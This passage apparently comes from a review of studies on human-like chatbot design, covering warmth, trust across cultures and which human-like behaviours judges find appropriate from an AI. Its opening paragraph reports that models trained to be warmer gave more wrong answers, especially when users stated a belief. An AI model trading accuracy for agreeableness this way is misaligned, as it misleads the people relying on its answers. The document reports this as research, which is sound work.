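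*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warmer gave more wrong answers, and that the increase was larger when the user had stated a belief. A developer who trains a chatbot to be warmer could therefore end up with one that people trust slightly more but that is right less often. This combined effect is plausible but not established, because the findings on trust and accuracy come from different experiments, which used different models and different ways of adding warmth.

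*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) found that people trusted automation more after using its chatbot, and attributed the increase partly to human-like features. But trust could also have risen simply because people found the chatbot useful. The paper recommends making a chatbot's "bot-ness" explicit while keeping the benefits of a human-like interface.

Results were more mixed in the largest experiment, in which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a name, an informal tone, varied response times and a warm, empathic manner. People rated it 0.39 points more human-like, on a five-point scale, than the most machine-like version. The researchers measured trust with questions and a game played for real rewards, and found that it did not rise in every country. Designs that increased trust or engagement in one country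 could reduce them in another.

The researchers conclude that human-like design isn't risky in itself and that its effects depend on culture. Their results are evidence against the claim that human-likeness always increases trust. But the most human-like version seemed significantly more human only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, not in Egypt, India or Japan. Where the design barely changed how human the chatbot seemed, unchanged trust is weak evidence about the effect of human-likeness. The conversations also avoided sensitive topics, while the most serious worries are about people who confide in a chatbot over a long period.

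### Which behaviours suit a chatbot

People may welcome some human-like behaviours from a chatbot but not others. Kim, Bowler and Gatys tested this in *Examining Human-Like Behaviors in LLMs* with 21,000 conversations generated in March and April 2026. They had a model play five kinds of user, including a socially isolated user and one who trusts AI too much, with 1,050 opening messages for each. The chatbots were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, the last two from OpenAI.

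Empathy was the most common human-like behaviour in all four, and it more than doubled when the simulated user seemed emotionally vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the most claims about itself and did the most to build relationships, but it also did the most to maintain boundaries, for example by acknowledging its limitations or suggesting that the user seek help. A single human-likeness score would not show this combination.

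Employees of a US technology company then judged 1,077 of the replies, with three people reading each one. They rated how appropriate each behaviour was from an AI, and how appropriate it would be from a person who wrote the same words. They judged claims to have feelings, a body, a personal identity or a relationship with the user to be less appropriate from an AI than from a person. They judged refusing a request or admitting a limitation to be more appropriate from an AI. Because the wording was the same, the difference must come from who the supposed writer was, although asking the two questions one after the other may have encouraged different answers.

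The judges also rated replies with empathy or agreement as more helpful and better for the user, and they rated replies that claimed human qualities lower on both measures. These are correlations, and agreement can please people while reinforcing their mistakes, so Kim and colleagues recommend preserving empathy and agreement only with caution.

If these judgements are right, people's behaviour is a poor target for some traits. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, 68% of the Reddit comments in the second study described the writer's own experiences, such as having been through the same thing. In the first study, 17% of the human replies did this, and none of the models' replies did. A comparison that included self-disclosure would rate the models as less human-like for this difference, but a model could only match people by inventing a past, which the judges found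 inappropriate.

A developer might therefore want a chatbot to keep its empathy but stop claiming to have feelings. Kim and colleagues tried to do this by instructing GPT-4.1 mini. Their handwritten instructions reduced the unwanted claims, but they also raised empathy by 8 percentage points and acknowledgements of limitations by nearly 13, although both were supposed to stay the same. Instructions refined by an automated method came closer to the targets, but they also made the chatbot show curiosity about the user almost 8 percentage points less often, which was not a requested change.
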